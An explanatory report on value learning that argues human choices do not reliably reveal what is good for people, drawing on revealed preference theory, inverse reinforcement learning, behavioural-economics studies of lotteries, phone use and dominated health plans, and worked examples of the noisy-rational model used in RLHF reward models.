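# Bad decisions and value learning: why human choices do not show an AI what is good for people

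## What people choose and what is good for them

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer people's values from evidence instead of having a programmer write them down. Most of the evidence is behaviour, such as purchases, clicks, ratings and the routes people drive. But people make mistakes, and a mistaken choice looks like any other from the outside.

Suppose a woman buys a $2 lottery ticket every Friday. The prize is $1 million and her chance of winning is one in ten million, so the ticket is worth ten cents on average. She believes the chance is one in a hundred thousand, which would make it worth ten dollars. An observer who assumes she knows the true odds has to explain why she gives up $1.90 a week, and will probably conclude that she enjoys gambling. Another observer, who knows what she believes, will conclude only that she wants more money. If both then tried to help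 her, the first would offer her more gambling, while the second would tell her the true odds.

A man who smokes every day and wishes to stop need not be wrong about any fact. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a smoker like him to show that a model can predict a person's behavior well and still miss what the person values. It can correctly predict each day that he will smoke tomorrow and still miss that he wants to quit. Many smokers are in his position. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, cite American figures for 2000 in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day during the past year in a failed attempt to quit.

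An observer may conclude that the woman preferred the ticket to the two dollars, given what she believed about it, and that the man chose the cigarette each time he had to decide. Inferring what either of them values requires some further assumption about how they choose.

### Why anyone would learn values from behaviour

Writing the values down is hard, even for small tasks. If we reward a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A good driver constantly trades speed against safety and comfort, but few drivers could say how many seconds a smoother turn is worth. It is easier to let a program learn by watching someone who drives well.

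Data about people's behaviour is also plentiful, and nobody has to fill in a form to provide it. Social networking sites already use people's past behaviour to choose which stories, advertisements and possible contacts to show them.

Economists have traditionally dismissed what people say they want because people lose nothing by saying it. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those said they would raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Beshears and colleagues think a good account of human choice should explain the answers as well as the behaviour, even though a sceptic would take the employees' inaction as proof that the answers were worthless. They think it would be strange to work out someone's preferences without considering that person's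 own view of them. Researchers can also question people when there is no choice to observe, for example by asking a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she means to eat.

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists took up the problem long before computer scientists did. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands traces their theory of consumer choice back to the 1870s, when "utility" meant felt pleasure and pain. Nobody could measure those feelings accurately, and by the 1930s economists had largely retreated to rankings, which showed that a person preferred one thing to another but not by how much. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and "start anew", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. He wanted to define preference by choice and leave out mental states.

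Samuelson's approach, later called revealed preference theory, requires choices to be consistent. If a shopper takes A when she could have had B, she should take B only when A is not available. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can rank the options so that everything she took was the best she could get. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to use this to tell, from a consumer's purchases alone, whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off.

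That last step needs more than consistency, since the woman who buys a ticket every Friday and the man who lights a cigarette every morning are both consistent. Most economists never followed Samuelson in removing mental states from the theory. One argument for keeping them is that a student's choice of degree depends on what she thinks it will lead to, so the choice alone does not show how she ranks the outcomes. The practice of equating choice with welfare has lasted better. Seventy years after Samuelson's proposal, Beshears and colleagues wrote that economists assessing a policy "almost always" treat what people choose as what is in their interest.

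The question came up in computer science in 1998, when the AI researcher Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, according to the online forum LessWrong. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a formal statement of how good each action or outcome is. The program then searches for the policy (the rule for what to do in every situation) that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's observed actions and infers the goals that would explain them. Russell wanted a solution partly because nobody can directly see the reward functions that humans and animals have.

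Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave methods for recovering a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and suggested picking one that makes the observed policy stand out most clearly from worse ones. These methods assume that the behaviour is optimal. That may be close enough to the truth for an expert driver, but for the smoker it implies, without any further evidence, that he values smoking above stopping. Later work usually allows for some random noise in the choices, but Evans and colleagues point out that this does not help with errors that follow a pattern.

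### Preferences, and what "good for" means

This report distinguishes three kinds of preference. A person's revealed preference is the ranking implied by their choices, taken at face value. Their stated preference is what they say they want. Their normative preference is what they would choose if they made no mistake, by whichever standard of mistake is in use. All three probably agree when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but the first two differ when a smoker says he wants to quit and keeps smoking.

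Revealed preferences can change with the way a choice is presented. In lecture slides, Laibson (2010) gives rounded figures for how many workers at a hypothetical typical American firm have joined the pension plan after a year in the job. If they have to sign up unprompted, 40% join. If they need only tick a box, 50% do. If the firm requires everyone to decide, 70% join, and if it enrols everyone and lets them leave, 90% are in the plan. Laibson asks which of these four figures is the normative preference. The gap is just as wide in measured data. At four companies that switched to automatic enrolment, participation six months after hiring was between 25% and 43% under the old rule and between 86% and 96% under the new one. The new enrolment rule probably did not change what half the workforce wanted for their old age.

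Answering that question requires a view about what is good for the workers. Philosophers use "good for" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Giving money away may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits the usual division of theories of well-being to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who sorted them into three families in 1984.

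According to one family of theories, what is good for a person is getting what they want. Defenders of this view usually count only what the person would want if they were fully informed and reasoned calmly and without errors. According to a second family, what is good for a person is feeling well. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known defender of this view, took it to mean the balance of pleasure over pain, measured by how long each lasts and how intense it is. According to a third, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical examples are friendship, health and knowledge.

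Whether the lottery ticket was a good purchase can depend on the standard used. Perhaps the woman would not buy it if she knew the odds, in which case buying it is a mistake by the full-information standard. But it may also give her six days of happy daydreaming that she could not have had for less money, which would make it a good purchase by the standard of feeling. Someone who includes knowledge on the list of things that are good for people will think her false belief makes her worse off, even if she never finds out and never minds. So an observer who knows everything about the woman, including her beliefs, still has to pick a standard before calling her purchase an error, and philosophers and economists disagree about which to pick.

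### How choices go wrong

Some choices are mistakes by almost any standard. These mistakes have different causes, and each cause misleads an observer in a different way.

The simplest reason people choose what isn't good for them is a false belief. A woman walks across town to a noodle shop that has closed because she thinks it is still open. An observer who doesn't know this may wrongly conclude that she likes long walks.

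A person can also know the facts but misjudge the probabilities, as the lottery player does. Workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares seem to make the same mistake. In surveys they rate those shares, on average, as less risky than a fund spread over many companies, although their wages already depend on the same firm. An AI that took their portfolios at face value would infer that they like taking risks.

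Temptation works differently, because the person may have no mistaken beliefs. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose a trip to the gym causes 4 units of discomfort that day and brings 6 units of benefit in the following period, and the person gives half weight to everything that isn't happening right now. A week ahead, she values the trip at −2 + 3 = 1, so she plans to go. On the day, the discomfort gets its full weight and the value falls to −4 + 3 = −1, so she stays at home. A record of her behavior would show that she stayed at home, but not that she would have chosen the gym if asked in advance.

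Poor planning often occurs alongside temptation but is a separate failing. An employee dislikes the savings plan her firm has put her in and means to switch next week. Each day, she is right that one more day's delay costs almost nothing. But she never takes into account that she will reason the same way next week, so years pass without her switching.

Inattention leads people to pay late fees. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee reduces a cardholder's chance of paying it again the next month by a third. If people were deliberately spending $30 for the option of paying late, they would have no reason to stop once they noticed the price. The decline over time is some of the better evidence an observer can get that the early fees were mistakes.

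Sellers can also cause mistakes on purpose. Funds that track the S&P 500 index of American shares sell essentially the same product, yet the most expensive charge roughly ten times as much as the cheapest. This gap is partly due to marketing, and differences in customer service do not explain it. But persuasion does not always lead to mistakes. Some people prefer Pepsi in blind tastings but buy Coke because they feel good drinking it from a Coke bottle. The advertising may have added to their enjoyment.

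### Slips, systematic errors and regret

More data can correct for random errors, but not for systematic ones, which lean the same way each time. Suppose someone prefers tea but presses the coffee button by accident one morning in ten. After a hundred mornings, the machine's record shows about ninety teas, and anyone reading it will correctly infer that she prefers tea. The smoker's error is systematic. He smokes every day, so the longer an observer watches him, the more confident the observer becomes in the wrong conclusion. Adding more people does not help if they all err in the same direction, as Beshears and colleagues suspect the workers who hold their employer's shares do.

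The word "regret" has two meanings in this field, and the difference matters if regret is used to tell the choices people stand by from the ones they don't. In ordinary speech, regret is the feeling of wishing one had chosen otherwise. In the mathematics of learning, formal regret is the value lost, under a given reward function, by following a policy that is not the best one.

Felt regret can be low when formal regret is high, and the reverse. If only money counts, the lottery player's formal regret is $1.90 per ticket. If she wins the million on her third Friday, she will be delighted with her decision, but the formal regret of her policy will still be $1.90 per ticket, because it depends on the odds, not on whether she happens to win. A man who stakes $1 on a fair coin toss that would win him $3, and loses, may regret it all evening, even though the bet had no formal regret. A more basic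 problem with using formal regret as evidence is that calculating it requires a reward function, which is what the observer was trying to find.

An observer sees only people's behaviour, which their values and errors produce together. Imagine two households that save the same small amount each month. One expects heavy medical bills in old age but does not much care about being poor then. The other cares a great deal but does not know how fast health costs are rising (official American projections for 2005 to 2015 put the growth at 7.2% a year). A system that learns values from behaviour would start with identical bank statements, and would have to work out from them both how much each household cares about its future and how badly it has misjudged that future.

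## How much of what people choose is error

For some kinds of choice, economists have tried to separate people's values from their mistakes by gathering evidence besides the choices. One of the most thorough attempts concerns lottery tickets. Americans spent $87 billion on state lotteries in 2019, or $679 per household, which is more than they spend on music, books, video games, cinema tickets and sports tickets combined. The two largest games, Mega Millions and Powerball, return about a third of the ticket price to players on average. Either many people are making a mistake, or they get something from a ticket besides the chance of winning.

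### Lottery tickets

*What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much lottery spending comes from bias. The earlier working paper (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2021) gives the full method.

They began with natural experiments, in which something changes what buyers face for reasons unrelated to the buyers. If nobody wins a jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw. The winning numbers are random, so rollovers are random too, after adjusting for the number of tickets sold. In 2014 the Powerball jackpot varied between $40 million and $237 million, so the chance of winning it was worth between 15 cents and $1.25 per ticket. Across ten years of draws, ticket sales rose by nearly a fifth for each ten-cent increase in that value. In California the second prize also rolls over, and its value per ticket varied almost as widely, but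 buyers did not respond to it. Powerball and Mega Millions also each doubled their ticket price from $1 to $2, several years apart, and sales fell by roughly 40% each time.

Together these responses show how much weight buyers give to the jackpot. In the economists' model:

response to jackpot ÷ response to price = (decision weight ÷ true probability) × value of an extra dollar to a winner

Both responses are to a one-dollar change in either what the jackpot is worth per ticket or the ticket's price. The decision weight is the probability of winning implied by buyers' behavior. The last term is below 1 because an extra dollar means less to a multimillionaire than to an ordinary buyer. If buyers used the true probability, the left side would therefore be below 1, but in the data it is about 3.4. The economists estimate that buyers give the jackpot 230 times the weight its true probability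 would justify.

Buying more tickets when the jackpot is huge and ignoring the second prize need not be a mistake. Someone who buys a ticket for the pleasure of imagining a win would do the same. So Lockwood and colleagues surveyed 2,879 members of a panel built to represent American households. They asked how much each person spent on lotteries and measured six biases that might raise that spending.

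| Possible bias | What the survey measured | Answer counted as unbiased | Clear link with spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak self-control | Whether people think they play too much | "The right amount" | Yes |
| Financial illiteracy | Eight questions on finance and arithmetic | All eight correct | Yes |
| Statistical mistakes | Questions on coin flips and the average value of simple lotteries | The best score in the survey | Yes |
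| Overconfidence | Own expected winnings against the average player's | No difference | No |
| Beliefs about payouts | Share of ticket money that goes to prizes | 60% | Yes |
| Overrating money | Effect of an extra $100,000 on life satisfaction | 0.071 points out of 10 | No |

The last column adjusts for differences in income, education and other background, and for three questions about taste: how people feel about risk, whether the lottery seems fun, and whether they enjoy thinking about winning. The economists used a regression to estimate how much more people spend as each bias rises, among people who are alike on these measures. They then predicted what each person would spend if all their answers were unbiased. If someone spends $20 a month and her biases add up to 0.5 on the regression's scale, the prediction is (20 + 1) ÷ e^0.5 − 1, or about $11.70. Over the whole sample, predicted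 spending was 43% lower than actual spending.

Some errors reduced spending. The average respondent thought only 29% of ticket money went to prizes, about half the true share. Lockwood and colleagues estimate that this mistake lowers spending by about a tenth, so correcting it alone would increase ticket sales.

They put the remaining 57% down to anticipation, entertainment and other factors. This figure is everything the six measures did not explain, so it also includes any bias the survey did not ask about. But there is some direct evidence that people like playing. In the survey, 71% said they played the right amount, and more said "too little" than "too much". Lockwood told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that he started out sceptical and became convinced that people get real enjoyment from lotteries.

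### Why a regression is weaker than an experiment

The 43% figure assumes that a person without biases has perfect self-control, scores as well as the best respondents, and knows the payout rate. It also assumes that other people would spend as she does if they became like her in these respects. The survey cannot establish this, because people who do badly at arithmetic may differ from people who do well in ways it didn't measure. For example, they may live in places with less to do in the evening. If they buy tickets out of boredom, the regression will wrongly attribute those purchases to poor arithmetic.

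This worry is practical as well as theoretical. When the economists added the three questions about taste, the estimated effects of the biases shrank considerably, and another question might shrink them again. Researchers could avoid the problem with an experiment in which they taught probability to a randomly chosen half of a group and compared how many tickets the two halves bought afterwards. Random selection would even out the differences that nobody had thought to measure.

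Lockwood and colleagues warn that their prediction is not a causal effect, but they have to treat it as one in their policy analysis. On that assumption, they conclude that about 30% of the excess weight people put on the jackpot is bias, and that the big lotteries do more good than harm, largely because they raise public money. If bias were more than about twice their estimate, the lotteries would do more harm than good.

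### The same lottery, presented differently

*Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that influences buyers' beliefs about the odds of lotteries. To help understand loot boxes, which are packs of random prizes sold inside video games, the experiment paired 401 sellers with 401 buyers online and had each pair trade five lotteries. Every lottery had a 1% chance of a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins, a larger chance of 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing. On average a lottery was worth about four coins.

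One group of sellers had to show the odds plainly. A second group could add a sample of past results showing the five highest of 400 random draws. With a 1% chance of the jackpot, 400 draws contain four jackpots on average, so the sample was usually mostly jackpots. Buyers knew how the experimenters had picked the sample. A third group could merge the odds of different prizes, so that a buyer saw, for example, a 30% chance of "either 10 coins or 120 coins". A fourth group could use either trick or both. Sellers who had a choice used at least one trick more than three-quarters of the time.

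| What the buyer saw | Jackpots expected in 100 tries (true figure: 1) | Average bid, in coins | Value of the lottery if the buyer's belief were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain odds | 4.9 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Plain odds and the best draws | 9.4 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Merged odds | 18.6 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| Merged odds and the best draws | 21.2 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

Seeing the best draws nearly doubled buyers' estimates of their chances, even though the buyers knew how selective the sample was. Bids rose by 3.7 coins, but this falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Merging the odds had a larger and clearer effect on both estimates and bids. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues conclude that people overspend because they overestimate their chances. Their results support this, since the presentation no longer clearly predicts bids once they allow for buyers' beliefs.

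The buyers in the bottom row bid 23.1 coins for a lottery they thought was worth 30.8, which is what a cautious person would do. But their bid was more than five times what the lottery was actually worth, so anyone who assumes these buyers know the true odds would take them for keen gamblers, as with the woman who buys a ticket every Friday.

The experiment has weaknesses. The sellers chose how to present each lottery, so buyers did not see the different versions at random, although controlling for which lottery was on offer barely changes the results. It is also debatable whether the buyers who saw merged odds made a mistake. If all you know is that there is a 30% chance of one prize or the other, splitting it evenly gives you a 15% chance of the jackpot, close to the 18.6% that buyers guessed on average. Their guess was wrong but perhaps reasonable, except that they trusted a seller who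 stood to gain from the sale.

### Time on the phone

Phones may tempt people much as cigarettes tempt smokers. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers let a random group set daily time limits for their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the person could not override it on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them through the last weeks of the study. The group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six apps than people without the feature. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

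Calling the 22 minutes a mistake means favoring the limit a person set yesterday over what she wants with the phone in her hand. Allcott and colleagues do this by defining a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen for oneself in advance. This is a natural interpretation when someone pays for a limit, but screen time alone gives no reason to prefer the earlier wish to the later one.

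The researchers also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their phone use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped. So phone use is a habit, and cutting it now reduces it later. Each day's lapse therefore adds to the next day's use. Using a model that includes this effect, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The experiment measured 22 of those minutes directly. The rest depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly a habit fades.

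Carrera and colleagues challenged this kind of evidence, finding that people may sign up for a restriction to please an experimenter, or more or less at random. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, and that those who used the limits most also tended to report more trouble with their phones.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, add that participants differed widely. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for another 13%. A system that subtracted a third from everyone's phone use would be wrong about most people. They also note that apps have changed since 2020, with short videos now far more common, and that the surveys walked people through setting their limits, which probably made the effect larger.

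Time limits led people to rate their phone use as less compulsive, but had no statistically clear effect on their overall well-being. So the evidence that people overuse their phones is stronger when judged by their own plans than by how they feel. Either way, an app that treats time spent as a sign of what people want will count unwanted minutes as wanted.

### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

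Some choices are mistakes on a much weaker assumption, which is that people prefer more money to less. Suppose two health plans are identical except that one makes you pay the first $1,000 of your medical bills each year and the other only the first $750. If the second costs $500 more per year, it is always the worse deal, because it can save you at most $250. Economists call such a plan dominated. We can tell that the other plan would leave you with more money without knowing how ill you expect to be or how much you dislike risk.

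Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of an American firm whose insurance menu included many dominated plans. Most employees chose one, at an extra cost equal to 24% of their premiums. Employees on low incomes were more likely to do so. The economists used hypothetical choices to test whether people were paying to avoid ever facing a large bill, and concluded that the main cause was a poor understanding of how insurance works.

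Brooks and Hamman (2018) found that most employees in another workforce also missed the best plan. Even among those who answered the study's knowledge questions correctly, 35% had a dominated plan. Employees who had to make a fresh choice did no better, so keeping last year's plan by default does not explain the errors.

*Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses the records of a large public university to study this puzzle alongside another, which is that many people save too little to collect all the money their employer would add to their pension. This second choice is less clearly an error, since someone short of cash this month may have a good reason to turn the money down.

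Dominated plans are a problem for anyone who infers values from choices. Economists often estimate how much people dislike risk from the insurance they buy, and Bhargava and colleagues argue that their findings undermine this practice. No amount of risk aversion makes a dominated plan worth its price. A learner that assumed every choice was sensible would have to attribute the purchase to some other preference, such as a fondness for small deductibles for their own sake.

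### Letting a coin decide

Comparing prices can't show whether someone should leave a job or a marriage. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, instead asked people who could not make up their minds to toss a coin on a website. Some faced important decisions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship.

Comparing people who made a change with people who didn't would have had the same problem as the lottery regression, because those who go through with a change may already be more confident or have better prospects. The coin toss avoids this problem because only luck separated the people told to make a change from the people told to carry on as before. Those told to make a change were more likely to do so, and for important decisions they were also happier six months later and more satisfied with their decision. Levitt takes this as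 a sign that people may be too cautious about major changes.

Levitt's conclusion assumes that a decision is better if it leaves people happier after six months. Someone who stays in a hard job for the sake of her patients might not accept that. The result also comes from people who were undecided enough to use a coin toss and who answered a survey months later, so it does not show that contented employees should resign. But if Levitt is right, an observer who saw undecided people stay in their jobs and relationships and inferred that staying was best for them would often have been wrong.

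### Evidence besides the choice

These studies cannot be combined into a general rate of human error. The lottery figure is a share of dollars and the phone figure is a share of minutes, while the health-plan studies count people. Each study also defines a mistake differently. A phone user who breaks her own limit and enjoys every minute has made a mistake by Allcott and colleagues' definition, but perhaps not by Levitt's.

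In every case the researchers needed evidence besides the choice itself. Lockwood and colleagues tested what ticket buyers knew, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues asked bidders how often they expected to win. Allcott and colleagues let people restrict themselves in advance, and Levitt asked people later how they felt. Even the dominated health plans, which come closest to being obvious mistakes, look reasonable to someone who sees only the plan an employee picked and not the cheaper one offered alongside it.

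## How a learner turns choices into values

An economist who wonders why someone buys lottery tickets can quiz the buyer on probability, but a system that learns values usually has only a record of what the person chose and what else was available. The system assumes an error model, which is a rule for how often people choose something they value less than an alternative. It then looks for the values that make the recorded choices most likely under that rule, and acts to serve those values.

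Suppose a commuter passes a kiosk on 100 mornings and buys a $2 lottery ticket on 70 of them. She has only a vague idea of the odds. If she understood them, she would buy a ticket on 30 of those mornings. The learner's data include her 70 purchases and 30 refusals, but not what she would do if she were better informed.

### The noisy-rational formula

The usual error model is the noisy-rational one, in which people choose better options more often and their mistakes are random. *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how different mistakes affect this kind of inference, calls it the most popular model of its type. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in roughly this form:

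probability of choosing an option = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here exp is the exponential function and β is the rationality parameter. If β is zero, the person is equally likely to choose any option. As β rises, she picks the best option more often, and in the limit she always picks it. For values in between, she makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

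With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Rearranging this shows that β times the difference in value equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. If β is 1, the learner infers from the commuter's record that the ticket's value to her exceeds that of the two dollars by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If it had watched her choose when the ticket's odds were clear to her, it would have inferred a difference of ln(30/70), or about −0.85. The learner therefore concludes that she is better off with the ticket, although judging by her informed choices, she is better off with the two dollars.

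The formula reveals only differences. Adding 100 to the value of both the ticket and the money would leave every probability the same.

AI companies use the two-option form to train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the usual way to build a reward model from these picks. Engineers replace the last layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network until its numbers make the raters' picks as likely as possible, and use those numbers as the goal when training the chat model.

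If raters prefer answer A to answer B 70 times out of 100, A's score should end up about 0.85 above B's, as with the ticket. But perhaps nobody made a mistake, and 70 raters liked A while 30 liked B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling the judgments of people who disagree does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends partly on whom the company asked and how it combined their answers.

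Jeon and colleagues show that the formula also covers behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. If someone switches a robot off in a panic, the robot can treat this as a choice between "off" and "carry on", and infer that what it was about to do was very bad. But the learner has to guess which options the person had in mind. Perhaps the commuter was choosing between the ticket and a $2 chocolate bar, and refused the ticket on 30 mornings because she was hungry. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a wrong inference about the person's values.

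### Why a longer record doesn't help

The standard error of the learner's estimate, which measures how far chance is likely to shift the estimate, is 1 ÷ √(n × 0.7 × 0.3) for n mornings. For 100 mornings this is about 0.22, so the usual 95% range for the value difference runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. For 10,000 mornings with the same share of purchases, it is about 0.02, and the range runs from 0.80 to 0.89. Neither range includes the informed figure of −0.85, and the extra data only make the learner more confident that the ticket is good for her.

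A learner that starts out favouring the right answer will also end up favouring the wrong one. Suppose it considers only two possible differences, +0.85 and −0.85, and the correct one is −0.85. Each purchase is 7/3 times as likely under +0.85 as under −0.85, and each refusal is 3/7 times as likely. After ten typical mornings, with seven purchases and three refusals, the odds have shifted towards +0.85 by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. At this rate, even initial odds of a million to one in favour of −0.85 would be reversed within fifty mornings.

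Lowering β would not fix this, even though the commuter is evidently not very rational, because a positive β changes only the size of the values the learner infers, not their sign. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that standard reward models in effect set β to 1, and that estimating it requires some choices where the learner already knows what the options are worth. Choices between sums of money would work. If the commuter took the larger of two sums that differ by $1 on 73 mornings out of 100, β would be about 1 per dollar, and she would seem to value the ticket at 85 cents more than its price. If she took the larger sum 99 times out of 100, β would be about 4.6, and the 85 cents would shrink to 18.

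*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between comparisons instead of treating it as a fixed measure of how noisy people are. With a low β, the learner gives less weight to a choice that seems biased. This helps if the learner also has better evidence, but buying the ticket still counts slightly in its favour even when β is low.

Allowing for pure carelessness makes the estimate worse. Suppose the learner assumes that on one morning in ten the commuter chooses at random, with even odds. About five purchases and five refusals would then be random, leaving 65 purchases and 25 refusals that reflect her values. The inferred difference rises from 0.85 to ln(65/25), or 0.96. Random choices bring the record closer to an even split, so correcting for them moves the estimate further from zero.

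### The same formula in economics

Economists used this mathematics to infer preferences before AI researchers did, and Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the connection in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economists' version, the chooser makes no mistakes. Each option has a value that an observer can estimate, plus a daily fluctuation that only she knows about, caused by things like being short of change or in the mood to daydream. She adds the two and takes the option with the higher total. If the fluctuations follow a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, she buys on exactly the share of mornings that the noisy-rational formula predicts.

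AI researchers reached the formula in other ways. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used it to model people who make mistakes in carrying out their plans. Ziebart and colleagues instead looked for the most random policy that still matches certain totals in the data, such as how far drivers travel on each kind of road. They used this method to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and got nearly 80% of the paths in a test sample right. Rawat and Rust show that Ziebart's approach and the economists' are almost the same mathematically.

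The interpretation still matters when someone acts on the result. Suppose β is 1 per dollar, and a helper considers buying the commuter a ticket every morning. If her 30 refusals were slips, she now gains 85 cents on 70% of mornings, or about 60 cents on average, and the helper would raise this to 85 cents. On the economists' reading, she had a good reason to skip the ticket on those 30 mornings. Rawat and Rust's formula then puts her average gain at ln(exp(0.85) + 1), which is about $1.20, so the helper would make her worse off by lowering it to 85 cents. Both readings predict 70 purchases in 100 mornings, so counting purchases cannot show which is right.

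Both readings also assume that she knows the odds. The "dynamic" in the title refers to choices with later consequences. To learn from these choices, the learner has to include the value of whatever an option might lead to, so it needs to know what the person believed would follow. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Many AI methods implicitly assume the same by treating the consequences recorded in the data as the ones people expected. This assumption fails whenever the commuter misjudges the lottery's odds, and Rawat and Rust call it strong and possibly dubious.

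Sometimes researchers can do the reverse, assuming a person's goal and inferring their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that each server wanted to win the game, then used the serves to infer what the servers believed about their chances. The researchers concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. This works in tennis because almost nobody disputes what a server is trying to do, whereas the commuter may want the money, the daydream, or a chat with the man at the kiosk.

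### Three learners and one record

A learner's conclusions about the commuter depend heavily on its error model. Suppose her lottery ticket offers a 1 in 300 million chance of $300 million, which is worth $1 if every prize dollar counts in full. Three learners observe her choices over the 100 mornings. They measure value in dollars, and any learner that uses β sets it to 1.

One learner assumes that she always chooses perfectly. When she buys, it infers that the ticket is worth at least $2 to her, and when she refuses, that it is worth at most $2. Both can be true only if the ticket is worth exactly $2 to her. The chance of winning accounts for at most $1 of that, so the learner must conclude that she likes lottery tickets for their own sake.

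A learner that assumes people never err would reach even stranger conclusions elsewhere. Many people drive without a seatbelt. The learner would conclude that going without one is worth more to them than the added safety, and an AI designed to serve them on that basis would try to preserve unbelted driving far into the future. Humanity probably does less than it could to ensure its survival, so the learner would also conclude that people don't care very much whether humanity survives.

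Driving without a seatbelt isn't always irrational. A person rushing a friend to hospital may have more important things to think about, and any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal if the goal is odd enough. This supports the argument that choices don't show what is good for people, because when we call an unbelted driver foolish, we assume that he wants to live. A learner that treats every choice as perfect may not assume this, because the driver's behaviour seems to show otherwise.

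The learner that assumes random slips does slightly worse on the ticket. Its estimate of +0.85 would mean that the ticket is worth $2.85 to the commuter, and that she gets at least $1.85 of pleasure from it besides the chance of winning.

The remaining learner assumes that people inflate small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, suggested that this habit may help explain why both gambling and insurance attract people. In later work, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight that a person gives to a chance p of winning:

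weight = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the true probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. For a chance of 1 in 300 million, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the weight is close to p^0.61, or about 1 in 148,000, which is roughly 2,000 times the true probability.

Suppose this learner also allows for random slips, but assumes that the commuter buys tickets only for the prize. It still infers that the ticket *feels* worth $2.85 to her. But at odds of 1 in 148,000, winning needs to be worth only about $420,000 to her, in dollars as useful as those she has now. This is plausible even for a $300 million jackpot, because she would spend most of it on things she wants much less than what her present income buys. At the true odds, a ticket for a prize worth that much to her is worth about a seventh of a cent.

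| What the learner assumes | Inferred value of the $2 ticket | Why she buys | Purchases it expects if the odds are plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | $2.00 | She likes tickets | No change |
| Random slips | $2.85 | She likes tickets even more | 70 in 100 |
| Random slips and inflated odds | Less than 1 cent | She misjudges the odds | 12 in 100 |

If she knew the real odds, she would value the ticket at $1.15 and buy it 30 times in 100. Only the learner that allows for inflated odds correctly concludes that the ticket is a bad buy for her, but it underestimates the ticket's value because it ignores the pleasure she gets from playing. A learner that allowed for both pleasure and inflated odds would have to estimate two unknowns from one figure, her 70 purchases in 100, and many combinations would fit equally well. The same kind of problem remains even when the learner knows everything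 a person would do.

The curve is also uncertain at these odds. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students. The median student did overvalue a small chance, valuing a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payout. But Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and even a 1% chance is three million times larger than a chance of 1 in 300 million. Lockwood and colleagues used actual lottery sales to estimate a factor of 230 instead of 2,000, and they attributed only part of it to bias.

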